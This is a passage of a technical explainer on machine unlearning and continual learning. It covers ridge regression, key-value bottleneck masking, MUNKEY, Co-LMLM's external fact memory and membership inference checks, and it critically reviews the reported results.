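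The researchers tried to rule this out with a baseline they call ridge regression. Ridge regression fits a linear classifier by minimising its squared error plus a penalty on large weights, but they kept the usual classification error and trained by gradient descent with weight decay. They tested three strengths of decay on all five encoders, with both a linear probe and a small network. None of the 90 resulting models could learn the new classes effectively. But gradient descent still used only the current pair of classes at each stage, and weight decay doesn't restore information about the others.

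True ridge regression has an exact solution that avoids this problem. McDonnell, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *RanPAC*, used it for learning in sequence. Let $h_n$ be the feature vector of picture $n$, and let $y_n$ be a list with a 1 for the picture's class and a 0 for every other class. The weights $W$ come from two sums:

$$G = \sum_n h_n h_n^\top, \qquad P = \sum_n h_n y_n^\top, \qquad W = (G + \lambda I)^{-1} P$$

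Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty and $I$ is the identity matrix. The system can add each picture's contribution to $G$ and $P$ and then discard the picture. The order of the pictures doesn't affect either sum, so for a given $\lambda$ it doesn't affect the weights.

A simpler method stores the average feature vector of each class and assigns a new picture to the class whose average is closest in direction to the picture's own feature vector. Learning a new class doesn't change the averages of the old classes.

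McDonnell and colleagues tested both methods on CIFAR-100 in ten steps of ten classes, using a frozen ViT-B/16 image encoder. They also tried ridge regression on 10,000 random features, which they made by multiplying the encoder's 768 outputs by a fixed random matrix and applying a nonlinear function.

| Classifier on frozen ViT-B/16 features | Order of classes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Class averages | ten steps | 83.4% |
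| Ridge regression | ten steps | 87.0% |
| Ridge regression on random features | ten steps | 89.0% |
| Linear probe | mixed | 87.9% |

We can't compare these scores directly with the bottleneck's 54.7% and 64% on CIFAR-100, because the encoders differ. The linear probe on mixed data is a better reference. Ridge regression came within a point of the probe's score, and adding the random features raised the ridge regression score slightly. The full RanPAC method, which also adapts the encoder on the first ten classes, scored 92.2%. Training the whole encoder on mixed data gave 93.8%. These results date from 2023, so they may not reflect what the best methods achieve now.

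A classifier can avoid forgetting without local updates. In ridge regression, each new picture changes $G$, which can change the weights for every class. The classifier doesn't forget the old classes because the new weights are still the best fit to all the pictures so far. The bottleneck instead protects old classes by limiting how many of their entries each update changes.

The bottleneck could also learn by having each entry count how often pictures of each class reached it. The model could then average those counts over the codebooks. This would take one pass and give the same answer whatever order the pictures came in. If the estimate of the step sizes is right, 2,000 passes of gradient descent may do something quite similar. Comparing the two versions would show how much the longer training adds.

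### Tests on text

The language version by Diera and colleagues had mixed results. Besides the newsgroup pairs and the product reviews, they tested it on four language tasks from the GLUE benchmark, including judging sentiment and recognising paraphrases.

For the newsgroups and GLUE, the model was given the task each text belonged to and had a separate decoder for each task. The table compares the averaging version of the bottleneck with some of the alternatives. The bottleneck's keys came from unlabelled text from all the tasks.

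| Method | Newsgroups | Reviews | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, all weights trained | 54.0% | 88.5% | 62.1% |
| Frozen BERT, ordinary classifier | 96.4% | 87.4% | 71.9% |
| Frozen BERT, elastic weight consolidation | 96.8% | 86.2% | 66.5% |
| CTR (added modules that share knowledge between tasks) | 95.5% | 88.7% | 72.7% |
| Frozen BERT, bottleneck | 97.1% | 83.9% | 69.7% |

On the newsgroups, freezing BERT and giving each task its own classifier prevented almost all the forgetting. The bottleneck improved on that by only 0.7 points. Each training pass took about as long with the bottleneck as with the ordinary classifier on frozen BERT.

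On the reviews, the bottleneck had almost no forgetting to prevent, because an ordinary classifier on frozen BERT lost only 0.1 points of accuracy on earlier products on average. The bottleneck scored 3.5 points lower than that classifier. Diera and colleagues think that keeping updates separate makes it harder for the model to apply what it learns from one product's reviews to another's. A phrase like "broke after a week" is a complaint about most products, so it can be useful for an update from one product's reviews to affect how the model classifies others.

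They also ran a harder test in which the model had no task labels and used a single decoder for all the classes. It learned eight topics of Reuters news stories one at a time, from 100 examples each. After the last topic, the bottleneck with keys from Wikipedia scored about 82%. DER++, which mixes in stored examples from earlier topics, scored 17%, and an ordinary classifier on frozen BERT scored 3%.

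However, some topics make up much more of the test set than others. The ordinary classifier's accuracies after each of the eight steps add up to almost exactly 100%, which suggests that it always answered with the newest topic. If so, each accuracy is that topic's share of the test set, and the two largest topics make up 32% and 49%. The bottleneck's 82% could mean that it was right about four times in five on every topic, or that it classified little correctly beyond the two largest, which would be enough to score 81%. The larger of the two was learned third, so the bottleneck had at least remembered most of it through five more topics.

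The same problem affects a longer test with 52 topics, learned two at a time. The bottleneck scored 48% with keys from the news stories themselves and 45% with keys from Wikipedia, against 36% for DER++ and 3% for the ordinary classifier. One topic makes up about 42% of the test set, so always answering with that topic would score almost as well as the bottleneck. An average that weighted every topic equally would better measure how much the bottleneck remembers about the smaller topics.

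## Can a class be unlearned by switching off its keys?

A classifier with a discrete key-value bottleneck can forget a whole class without further training. On CIFAR-10, switching off about a sixth of the entries removed one of the ten classes and slightly raised accuracy on the other nine. Removing many classes does more damage, and the method is not well suited to removing single pictures.

Shah, Träuble and colleagues proposed the idea in *Unlearning via Sparse Representations* (2023). The results below come mostly from the final version, *Low Compute Unlearning via Sparse Representations* (2025). They kept the standard memory of 256 codebooks with 4,096 entries each, the averaging decoder, and the CLIP and ResNet50 encoders. But they trained on all the classes mixed together and placed the keys using the training pictures themselves, without labels.

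### Two ways to choose the entries

Shah and colleagues tested two procedures. "Unlearning via activations" runs all the training pictures of the unwanted class through the model, counts how often they reach each entry, and switches off the $N$ most used entries. "Unlearning via examples" runs only a random sample of those pictures and switches off every entry that any of them reaches.

Switching off an entry means setting its distance from every query to infinity. The search then returns the nearest key that is still available. If $S_c$ is the set of entries switched off in codebook $c$, the new choice is

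$$i'_c(x) = \arg\min_{i \notin S_c} \lVert R_c z(x) - k_{c,i} \rVert$$

When each lookup returns a single value, the logits of a picture $x$ change by

$$\Delta \ell(x) = \frac{1}{C} \sum_{c \,:\, i_c(x) \in S_c} \big( v_{c,\,i'_c(x)} - v_{c,\,i_c(x)} \big)$$

A picture that reached none of the switched-off entries keeps exactly the same output. A picture that reached some of them may keep its class, because a nearby key often has a similar value.

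Suppose a single codebook has keys on a line at positions 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7. Training on cars has made the values of the first three keys favour "car", and training on cats has made the values of the last two keys favour "cat". A and B are photographs of cars, and C is a photograph of an unusual cat that the encoder places rather close to the cars.

| Keys switched off | A (car, at 2.2) | B (car, at 0.9) | C (cat, at 4.2) |
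|---|---|---|---|
| none | key 2, "car" | key 1, "car" | key 3, "car" |
| 2 | key 3, "car" | key 1, "car" | key 3, "car" |
| 1, 2 and 3 | key 6, "cat" | key 6, "cat" | key 6, "cat" |

With the three car keys switched off, the model classifies both cars as cats. It also classifies C correctly for the first time, because the key that caused the earlier error is off.

In this method, the remaining keys determine how the network classifies a picture from the forgotten class. Some other methods specify the replacement. *Human Motion Unlearning* (2025), for example, finds the codes in a motion generator that are most strongly linked to harmful movements and replaces them with safe ones. *CodeUnlearn* (2024) applies codebook-based unlearning to language models.

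Both procedures from Shah and colleagues require knowing which entries the class uses, but not necessarily having the original pictures. A system could save the counts during the last pass of training, or use similar pictures from elsewhere, which should reach roughly the same entries.

### Removing one class from CIFAR-10

For the main tests, Shah and colleagues removed the class that the bottleneck had learned best. They expected this class to use the most entries, and so to share more of them with other classes.

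With the CLIP encoder, the model's test accuracy started at 96.50% on this class and 92.61% on the other nine. Switching off the 150,000 entries that the class used most cut its accuracy to 10%, the level of guessing. Its accuracy fell to 0.4% with 170,000 entries off and to 0% with 180,000. Accuracy on the other nine classes rose to 92.94% with 180,000 entries off and 93% with 200,000.

An accuracy of 0% is worse than guessing, but we should expect it here. Whenever the model trains on a cat, it lowers the score for "car" in the values that the cat reaches. When a car later reaches those values, they lower its score for "car". Linear classifiers retrained from scratch without the class also scored 0% on it.

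The small gain on the other classes amounts to about 30 of the 9,000 test pictures. The model had probably mistaken some of these for the forgotten class, like C in the example.

Using only a sample of the class's pictures worked about as well. The class had 5,000 training pictures, and switching off every entry reached by 2,500 of them brought its accuracy down to 10%. Its accuracy fell to 0% somewhere between 3,000 and 3,400 pictures, roughly two-thirds of the total, with accuracy on the other classes just above 93%.

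After switching off the entries, the researchers trained the bottleneck for ten more passes on the remaining classes. Its accuracy on those classes barely changed, which suggests that switching off the entries had done little damage.

The position of the keys mattered much more. When the researchers skipped the step that moves the keys towards the data, removing a class lowered accuracy on the other classes by 3% on CIFAR-10 and 13% on CIFAR-100, relative to its starting value. With that step included, accuracy rose by 0.4% on CIFAR-10 and fell by 0.2% on CIFAR-100. Badly placed keys presumably make different classes share more entries, so removing one class removes more of the entries used for the others.

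### Comparison with methods that retrain

Shah and colleagues compared their procedures with four methods that use further training:

- **Fine-tuning** continues training on the remaining classes only.
- **Retraining** starts again from scratch without the unwanted class.
- **NegGrad+** reduces the error on the remaining classes while increasing it on the unwanted one.
- **SCRUB** trains a copy of the model to agree with the original on the remaining classes and disagree with it on the unwanted one.

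The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and LACUNA-100, a set of photographs of 100 celebrities. The table gives the change in accuracy on the remaining classes, as a percentage of the starting accuracy. The first number in each cell is for CLIP and the second for ResNet50.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | LACUNA-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, most used entries | +0.36 / +0.04 | −0.20 / +0.26 | −0.17 / +0.21 | +0.15 / +0.04 |
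| Bottleneck, sampled examples | +0.45 / −0.07 | −0.36 / −0.34 | −0.09 / +0.17 | −0.03 / +0.04 |
| SCRUB | +1.62 / −0.07 | −0.91 / −0.94 | −1.10 / −0.26 | +7.31 / +0.74 |
| NegGrad+ | +0.49 / +2.13 | −0.63 / −0.85 | −1.34 / +6.73 | +2.45 / −0.85 |
| Fine-tuning | +1.94 / +0.48 | −1.91 / −0.46 | −2.21 / −2.96 | +0.88 / −2.25 |
| Retraining | +1.82 / +3.06 | −0.39 / +1.76 | −2.03 / +1.15 | +5.16 / −1.14 |

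Both bottleneck procedures cut accuracy on the unwanted class to zero in all eight tests. The other methods removed at least 98% of that accuracy in each test.

In every test, one of the two bottleneck procedures also changed accuracy on the remaining classes the least, as the researchers point out. But a larger change can be an improvement, and in six of the eight tests, at least one of the other methods raised accuracy by more than either bottleneck procedure did.

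The researchers ran the other methods without a bottleneck, on a linear classifier on top of the same frozen encoder, because they found that existing unlearning methods work better on that kind of model. The methods in the table therefore differ in both the classifier and the way they unlearn, and we can't separate the two effects.

The linear classifiers also had room to improve. To make the starting accuracies similar, the researchers stopped training some of them early, in two cases after a single pass. Further training on the remaining classes could raise accuracy just by continuing the training that had been cut short. This may explain why SCRUB gained 7% on ImageNet.

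They therefore repeated two of the SCRUB tests on fully trained linear classifiers, using ResNet50. SCRUB now lowered accuracy on the remaining classes by 1.15% on CIFAR-10 and 2.35% on CIFAR-100. But these classifiers started from higher accuracies, so the two methods finished nearly equal. The final accuracies work out to 82.5% for SCRUB and 82.1% for the bottleneck on CIFAR-10, and 61.6% and 62.0% on CIFAR-100.

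An even simpler way to score well on this test is to delete the classifier's output for the unwanted class. Accuracy on that class falls to zero, and every other picture the classifier already got right stays right. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that weakening the final weights for that class is a similar shortcut, but argue that a model could easily relearn those weights. In harder tasks, they argue, the bottleneck would sit deeper in the network, where lost information should be harder to recover. Their experiments don't test this. They show that switching off entries is precise, but not that it removes more than deleting an output would.

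### How much computation it saves

Shah and colleagues describe their procedures as at least 20 times more efficient than SCRUB, based on running times. The smallest gap was on CIFAR-10 with CLIP, where SCRUB took 289 seconds and sampling examples took 14. The largest was on LACUNA-100 with ResNet50, where SCRUB took 4,193 seconds and counting the most used entries took 1.5.

The factor of 20 does not hold against every method. The researchers also counted arithmetic operations, and these are the figures for CIFAR-10 with CLIP:

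| Method | Trillions of operations | Compared with "most used entries" |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, sampled examples | 14.91 | 0.7 times |
| Bottleneck, most used entries | 21.93 | 1 |
| Fine-tuning | 196.54 | 9 times |
| Retraining | 196.54 | 9 times |
| NegGrad+ | 393.08 | 18 times |
| SCRUB | 655.13 | 30 times |

The factor of 9 comes from the number of pictures each method processes. Fine-tuning and retraining each made one pass through the 45,000 pictures of the remaining classes, while counting entries took one pass through the 5,000 pictures of the unwanted class. In both cases, running the encoder on these pictures takes nearly all the computation. With more classes, the unwanted one is a smaller part of the data, so the factor grows. On the three larger problems, counting entries used at least about 100 times fewer operations than the most efficient alternative.

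Since the encoder never changes, a system could store the encoder's outputs once and reuse them. On CIFAR-10, this would reverse the comparison, and retraining the linear classifier would take less computation than using the bottleneck. Searching the bottleneck's keys for 5,000 pictures takes about 256 × 4,096 × 8 × 5,000 = 42 billion multiplications, as each key has eight numbers. The researchers count only 4.4 billion operations for the weight updates in retraining the classifier. The bottleneck would take less computation only if it had saved its counts during training.

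The ImageNet timings did use stored encoder outputs. With CLIP, SCRUB took 181 seconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for sampling examples and 0.8 seconds for counting entries. The saving is therefore real when there are many classes, but on a small problem like CIFAR-10 it comes mostly from not running the encoder again.

### What happens after several deletions

The CIFAR-10 class made up a tenth of the data but took up a larger share of the memory. The researchers had to switch off 170,000 to 180,000 of the memory's roughly one million entries, or 16% to 17%. That is about 660 to 700 of the 4,096 entries in each codebook.

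If each of the ten classes needed as many entries, they would need at least 1.7 million in total. That is more than the memory has, so the classes would have to share. Other classes may need fewer, since the researchers chose one they expected to use many. But unless the others need far fewer, removing one class's entries also removes some that other classes use.

The accuracy on the other nine classes shows that they could withstand this loss once. Each prediction averages 256 values, many of which stay the same, and a redirected lookup may find another key that favours the right class. Repeated deletions would gradually remove this redundancy. If the deletions did not overlap, five of them would remove over 80% of the memory, and a sixth would remove almost all the rest. In practice they would overlap, so later deletions would remove fewer additional entries. Even so, the remaining classes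 and any new ones would have only the surviving entries to use.

With more classes, the share of memory that must be switched off to forget one class can be even more disproportionate. On LACUNA-100 with ResNet50, the person to be forgotten was one of 100, but the model still recognised 13% of that person's test pictures after 55,000 entries, or 5% of the memory, had been switched off.

Shah and colleagues tested removing up to ten randomly chosen classes at once from CIFAR-100, repeating each test five times. The damage to the remaining classes grew with the number removed, becoming significant beyond six classes when they sampled examples and beyond eight when they chose the most used entries. The caption in their 2024 version gives the dataset as CIFAR-10, which must be an error because removing ten classes from CIFAR-10 would leave none. The text of that version and the final caption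 both give CIFAR-100.

The two procedures plausibly differ because a sample of cars may include a few unusual ones that use entries mostly used by cats. The sampling procedure switches off those entries too. Choosing the entries that cars use most would leave them on, because few cars use them. This difference matters more as the number of deletions rises.

SCRUB worked better for many deletions when the encoder was CLIP, keeping the loss on the remaining classes below 1% throughout. With ResNet50, it did worse than both bottleneck procedures when only a few classes were deleted, and about as well when more were. Switching off entries only removes capacity and can't adjust the remaining weights after a deletion, as a method that retrains can.

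### Why a single picture is harder to remove

Shah and colleagues warn that their procedures are not suited to removing individual pictures. Suppose we want the model in the five-key example to forget only the car A, at position 2.2. Switching off its key, at 2, sends A to the key at 3, which was trained on other cars, so the model still outputs "car". To change that output, we would also have to switch off the keys at 1 and 3, but then the model would misclassify B, which we did not want it to forget.

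With 256 codebooks, switching off the 256 entries that one picture reaches also redirects each lookup to the next nearest key, which usually belongs to the same class. We can remove a class because its entries form a region that we can switch off as a whole, whereas a single picture has no region of its own.

The reason for the deletion determines whether the unchanged answer counts as a failure. If A was a cat wrongly labelled as a car, the model should stop calling it a car. If A's owner has withdrawn consent, the answer may be acceptable, because a model that had never seen A would probably call it a car too.

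Switching off the entries that A reaches removes every value that training on A changed directly, along with whatever training on other pictures had stored there. A's indirect effects remain, because A helped to position the keys and its changes to shared values affected how the model then learned from other pictures. Checking whether the model still outputs "car" does not establish whether an outsider could detect these traces.

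Laguna, da Silva Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Models Designed to Forget*, built MUNKEY, a system whose memory lets individual training pictures be deleted. The memory has one entry for each training picture. The key is a fixed vector from a frozen encoder, and the value is a trained vector that the classifier receives alongside the picture. For a new picture, the system finds the nearest stored keys, makes one prediction with each of their values, and averages the predictions. Deleting a training picture means deleting its entry, which takes practically no time.

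Laguna and colleagues tested how accurately a model should classify pictures it has forgotten by training the same design without a random tenth of the CIFAR-10 training pictures. This retrained model classified 92.05% of the missing pictures correctly, almost the same as its 92.38% on ordinary test pictures. High accuracy on forgotten pictures is therefore normal when the model was trained on similar ones. After deletion, MUNKEY differed from the retrained model by an average of 0.56 points over four measures, three of accuracy and one of whether an outsider could tell which pictures it had trained on. Among methods that modify an ordinary network after training, the closest differed from its own retrained version by 2.71 points.

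MUNKEY loses part of the bottleneck's guarantee in achieving this, because its classifier's shared weights train on every picture. To keep information about each picture inside its own entry, the researchers sometimes hid the picture or its stored value during training, and sometimes substituted the values of neighbouring pictures. They say the design encourages this separation but does not formally guarantee it.

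## Is the information gone once the entries are removed?

Removing entries destroys only the information those entries held. A network with a masked bottleneck can score 0% on a class while its frozen encoder still separates that class's pictures from all the others. Newer designs train the network so that the removable entries hold the information. After those entries are removed, the network behaves almost like one that never saw the data, though tests still detect traces of the data in the shared weights.

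### Three standards for forgetting

When researchers say that a model has forgotten something, they may mean any of three things:

- **Suppression:** the model's output no longer shows the knowledge.
- **Retraining match:** the model behaves like one trained from scratch without the forget set.
- **Irrecoverability:** nobody can get the knowledge back out of the system, even with access to its weights and some further training.

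A system can meet one of these standards and fail another. Deleting a classifier's output for "car" achieves suppression but does not remove what the network learned about cars. A network retrained without one photograph of a car achieves a retraining match by definition, but it will probably still label that photograph "car". Irrecoverability is the hardest to establish, because a failed attempt at recovery may only mean that the attacker chose a poor method.

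The right standard depends on the reason for the deletion. Someone who withdraws consent wants their pictures to have no further influence, so the edited model should match one retrained without those pictures. A company that must stop its system from recognising a person's face has to make the information impossible to recover, and even retraining may not achieve that if the encoder can already tell faces apart.

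### What a masked bottleneck still contains

The masking procedure of Shah and colleagues suppresses a whole class, but it only sets each masked entry's distance to infinity and leaves the trained value in storage. Anyone who can edit the stored model could reset the distances and immediately recover the class. Making the class unrecoverable therefore requires at least erasing the values.

Erasing the values may not be enough either, because the list of masked entries still contains information about the forgotten class. Someone could run a new picture through the encoder and count how many of its 256 lookups would have landed on a masked key. A car would probably hit many and a cat few, so the count could be used to detect cars. Deleting the keys as well removes the list, but cars would then tend to lie unusually far from their nearest remaining key, so they might still be detectable.

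The encoder comes before the bottleneck, so masking does not change it. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the encoder may retain information about the forget set, and that one could therefore call their method "weak unlearning". They reply that masking changes the network's intermediate activity and not just its final output. They also suggest training the encoder further as a possible remedy.

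Relearning the class from the encoder's output should take little computation. With ResNet50, a class-average classifier needs one vector of 2,048 numbers for cars, which can be computed in a single pass through some labelled pictures, without gradient descent. McDonnell and colleagues computed their class averages from the full training set, so their results don't show how few pictures would be enough.

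But the masked model could relearn cars quickly even if the forgotten pictures left no trace, because the encoder had learned what cars look like in pretraining, before it processed any CIFAR-10 pictures. A bottleneck retrained without cars would use the same encoder and could learn them just as quickly. A fair test would train the masked model and the retrained model on the same few labelled cars and compare how fast they learn. The masked model fails to match the retrained one only if it learns faster.

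The edited model might well have a small advantage over a model retrained without cars. The pictures of cars helped to position its keys, so the keys are denser where cars lie. The retrained model would have fewer keys there.

### How 0% accuracy can reveal a deletion

Researchers often use a membership inference attack to check whether the edited model matches one retrained without the deleted examples. In this attack, an attacker tries to work out whether a model trained on a given example. Networks tend to be more confident about examples they trained on, so unusually high confidence suggests that an example was in the training data. After a successful deletion, the attacker should do no better than chance at telling deleted examples from ones the model never trained on.

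Pushing accuracy as low as possible can therefore backfire. Shah and colleagues note that complete unlearning may be undesirable when membership attacks are a concern, and say their method can be extended to defend against them. For a whole class, 0% accuracy is the right target, since a model retrained without any cars would never predict "car". But 0% is far too low for individual pictures, because a retrained model would classify most of them correctly. If the model got them all wrong, an outsider could identify the deleted pictures.

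A milder form of this happened when Laguna and colleagues tested Amnesiac, an unlearning method that trains the network on random labels for the forget set. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, it cut accuracy on the forgotten pictures to 94.1%, while a retrained network scored 98.5% on them. The membership attack ranked a random forgotten picture as more likely to be training data than a random unseen one 32.6% of the time, where chance is 50%. An attacker who reversed the ranking would score 67.4%. The network's predictions on the forgotten pictures had become unusually uncertain, so someone holding a patient's image could make a fair guess at whether that patient had asked for its removal.

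Masking could leave a similar clue. When Shah and colleagues choose entries by sampling, all 256 lookups of a sampled picture move to other entries, while a new picture from the same class may still reach a few entries that are on. Both pictures get the wrong label, but their class probabilities could differ enough for an attacker to tell them apart. Switching off fewer entries would raise accuracy on the class, but even if the average accuracy were right, the outputs for individual pictures could still be wrong.

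### Training a network for later deletion

MUNKEY has one entry for each training picture, but its classifier's shared weights are also trained on every picture. If those weights memorise a picture, deleting the picture's entry doesn't remove what they memorised.

An experiment by Laguna and colleagues shows that information can remain in the shared weights after the entries are removed. They removed the trainable values, where the network can store a picture's details, and passed the fixed keys directly to the classifier. They trained this version on CIFAR-100 and then deleted a random tenth of the training pictures. The shared weights had memorized the pictures, so the network still classified 99.5% of the deleted ones correctly, compared with 74.8% for a retrained copy.

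The standard design did much better on the same task. The table compares it with methods that modify an ordinary network after training. The membership score is again the attacker's ranking accuracy. The attacker uses 64 reference models to estimate how confident a network usually is with and without a given picture in its training set.

| Method | Test accuracy | Accuracy on forgotten pictures | Membership score |
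|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, retrained | 47.2% | 47.0% | 49.9% |
| Further training of the last layer only | 49.0% | 94.5% | 77.9% |
| SCRUB | 47.5% | 76.7% | 68.7% |
| NegGrad+ | 46.7% | 61.9% | 60.5% |
| Further training that pushes weights to zero | 33.4% | 33.5% | 50.1% |
| MUNKEY, retrained | 76.2% | 76.1% | 49.9% |
| MUNKEY, entries deleted | 76.6% | 80.8% | 53.3% |

In an ordinary network, training only the last layer preserved test accuracy, but an attacker could easily identify the forgotten pictures. Pushing weights to zero hid them from the attacker but lowered test accuracy by 14 points.

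MUNKEY avoided most of that trade-off but did not quite match its retrained version. It correctly classified about 240 more of the 5,000 forgotten pictures, a difference of 4.8 percentage points. Those pictures' entries had been removed, so the extra accuracy must come from what the rest of the system learned while training on them.

Some of MUNKEY's advantage also comes from relying less on memorising, which leaves less to undo. The retrained ordinary network was 40 points more accurate on its training pictures than on new ones. The difference was 24 points for MUNKEY, because its pretrained key encoder helped it to generalise. To check that the encoder was not retaining information about deleted pictures, Laguna and colleagues trained one from scratch on a separate fifth of the data, which contained none of the pictures they might later delete. MUNKEY still stayed close to its retrained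 version.

They also deleted all 5,000 training pictures of a CIFAR-10 class. MUNKEY still labeled 3.7% of the deleted pictures correctly, averaged over the ten classes. A retrained model scored 0%, and so did the masked bottleneck on its test pictures. With no entries left for the class, MUNKEY's correct labels could only have come from its shared weights. The bottleneck with an averaging decoder has no shared weights that learn the task, so whole classes are easier to remove from it.

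The evidence on single pictures is limited. In 20 trials that each deleted one picture, the attacker ranked the deleted picture at the 54th percentile on average among 50 pictures of the same class, compared with the 50th for retrained models. Chance would typically shift an average of 20 such ranks by about six points, so this four-point difference means little.

When the researchers withheld the memory from the trained network at test time, the attack did little better than chance on what remained. But all these attacks used only the model's outputs, and someone with access to the weights could try other methods. Deletion can also merely mask an entry, because the researchers implement it by setting the entry's similarity to minus infinity. As with the bottleneck, the operator would also have to erase the stored vectors.

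### Keeping facts outside a language model

*CodeUnlearn* (2024) was an early attempt to give a language model removable parts. It passes some of the model's activations through a codebook of learned, discrete concepts, finds the codes linked to an unwanted topic, and removes them. But the rest of the network has also trained on text about the topic, so the model may still be able to use that knowledge without the removed codes.

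Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CO-LMLM*, try to keep facts out of the weights from the start. Their language model, Co-LMLM, looks facts up in an external memory as it writes:

1. When the model reaches a point where it needs a fact, it produces a special marker.
2. Its internal vector at that marker serves as the query.
3. A search returns the stored key most similar in direction to the query. The value is a short piece of readable text, such as a date or a name.
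4. The system inserts this text, and the model continues writing with the fact in view.

If no key is similar enough, the model continues using only its weights. The memory is therefore a nearest-key lookup with a cut-off, like GRACE, but its values are words a person can read.

An ordinary language model with a search tool does not offer the same control. It learned the facts in its weights first, so deleting a document from the search index leaves them there. Co-LMLM avoids this through its training. Language models normally learn by predicting every word of a text. Given "The Seneca Schoolhouse was built in Poolesville in 1866", training would reward the weights for producing "1866". Feldman and colleagues mark the date as a fact and leave it out of the training error:

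$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t \notin M} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the $t$-th token and $M$ is the set of positions inside marked facts. The model still receives "1866" as input when it predicts later words, but training doesn't directly reward recalling it. A further training term pulls the query at each marker towards the model's vector for a matching question, such as "When was the Seneca Schoolhouse built?", and away from its vectors for other questions.

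Removing the information depends on marking the facts, which has to be automated for a large corpus. Feldman and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro mark 60,000 documents, then trained smaller models on the results to mark the rest. They checked these smaller models on the openings of 25 Wikipedia articles, using another AI model to judge the results and reviewing several documents by hand. The smaller models missed 19 of 723 facts, or 2.6%. That rate is low, but the Wikipedia memory has about 240 million entries, and the sample suggests that about 11% of them are not real facts. If the sample is typical, the models missed nearly six million mentions of facts, and the weights trained on those in the ordinary way.

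Some of the generated questions also gave away their own answers or facts from later in the text. The researchers warn that this puts knowledge into the weights too.

### What the weights know with retrieval off

Feldman and colleagues measured what the weights had learned anyway by stopping the model from producing the marker, so it had to answer without the memory. The table shows their larger model, which has 360 million weights and was trained on web text and Wikipedia. The ordinary model has the same design and was trained on the same data, but without the external memory.

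| Test | Co-LMLM | Co-LMLM, retrieval off | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general trivia) | 36.9% | 9.2% | 18.6% |
| PopQA (little-known subjects) | 50.6% | 17.3% | 18.9% |
| SimpleQA (hard factual questions) | 21.7% | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| T-REx (completing factual sentences) | 54.5% | 33.3% | 50.5% |
| FactScore (correct claims in biographies) | 33.3% | 16.2% | 11.9% |

The drop from the first column to the second shows how much the model relies on its memory. Comparing the second column with the third shows how much knowledge stayed in the weights. Using only its weights, Co-LMLM answered half as many questions as the ordinary model on TriviaQA, two-thirds as many on T-REx, and nearly as many on PopQA.

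Some of these answers may be guesses. A model can often infer a person's nationality from their name, for example, and the ordinary model's PopQA score may come largely from such guesses. The biography result is harder to explain, because Co-LMLM without its memory got a larger share of its claims right than the ordinary model did. It may have made safer claims.

The test could also understate what the weights hold. Co-LMLM was trained to look up a fact before stating it, so it may do badly without the lookup even if its weights hold some of the knowledge. A stronger test of whether the facts are irrecoverable would first train the model briefly to answer without retrieval, using facts that aren't in the test.

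### Deleting fictitious authors

Real facts make poor tests of forgetting, because a model may have learned them from several places or may guess them. TOFU, a benchmark for unlearning, uses 200 invented authors with 20 questions about each. Feldman and colleagues added the invented authors' biographies to Co-LMLM's memory and trained the model on the marked TOFU data for ten passes. They then deleted the entries for 5% of the data, or ten authors and 200 questions.

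TOFU measures forgetting by statistically comparing the model's answers about the deleted authors with those of a model never trained on them. Co-LMLM passed, as the test found no significant difference (p > 0.05). It needed no further training and kept its accuracy on the other authors, on real authors and on general knowledge.

The comparison method, negative preference optimisation (NPO), trains a model to make the unwanted answers less likely. The researchers applied it to SmolLM2, an ordinary language model of the same size. NPO damaged the model's general usefulness and made it much worse at answering questions about authors it was supposed to remember. The two systems started from different models, so the unlearning method alone does not explain the gap.

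Passing the test does not prove that the information is gone. A p-value above 0.05 means the test found no clear difference between the models' answers, and with 200 questions it could miss a small one. The words around the marked facts were also in the training text, so the weights may still hold something about the deleted authors, such as a name or a typical phrase. TOFU checks only the models' answers, not whether knowledge can be recovered from the weights.

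### Recovery, damage and inference

Unlearning in ordinary language models involves the same tradeoff as in the CIFAR-100 image classifiers. A light update may teach the model to avoid an answer while leaving most of the knowledge in its weights, and further training could recover it. A heavier update affects more of that knowledge but also damages whatever else depends on the same weights, as NPO did on TOFU.

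Removing entries largely avoids the damage, provided that unrelated inputs do not depend on the same entries. It prevents recovery only of information stored nowhere else, so the result depends on how well training kept that information out of the shared weights. Removing entries from the masked bottleneck does not change what its encoder knows, MUNKEY's shared weights retain a little information about the deleted pictures, and Co-LMLM's weights retain any fact that the markers missed.

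Finding all the relevant entries is also harder outside a benchmark. In TOFU, the researchers know which entries belong to which author. Co-LMLM creates a separate entry for each marked mention, so a well-known fact may appear in thousands of entries from different documents. Each entry records its source document, so withdrawing one document is easy, but removing a fact requires finding every mention of it, however it is worded.

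Even if an operator finds and deletes every entry that states a fact, a model may still be able to infer it from other entries. Suppose the operator deletes every entry that gives a novelist's year of birth as 1970. Other entries may record that she published her first novel at 30 and that the novel appeared in 2000. A model that can combine these two lookups can work out the missing year. More capable models should be better at this, so a deletion that works today may fail when a stronger model uses the same memory.

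A retrained model with access to the same two entries could make the same calculation, so the deletion can match retraining and still fail on irrecoverability. Changing ordinary weights has the same weakness whenever the model keeps the supporting facts. An external memory at least lets the operator search for those facts and delete them too, but each further deletion removes a true fact that nobody asked the model to forget.

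## Why do edits to ordinary weights spread to other inputs?

Most language models have no separate entries to change or delete, so edits have to change the ordinary weights. The best-known methods treat part of the network as a key-value memory too, but the network uses nearly every entry in that memory to some degree for nearly every input. An edit for one input therefore also changes the memory's output for other inputs. A short formula gives the size of that change and shows which inputs an editing method can protect.

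### The feed-forward layer as a memory

Almost all language models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers carry information from one token to another, and feed-forward layers then process each token's vector separately. A feed-forward layer multiplies its input $x$ by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function $f$, and multiplies the result by another matrix. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, showed that we can read this as a memory lookup:

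$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

The rows of the first matrix act as keys $k_i$, and the rows of the second act as values $v_i$. To see whether the keys matched recognizable patterns, the researchers took 160 keys from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. They retrieved the 25 pieces of text that matched each key most strongly and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one for every key, such as text ending in "substitutes" or text about television shows.

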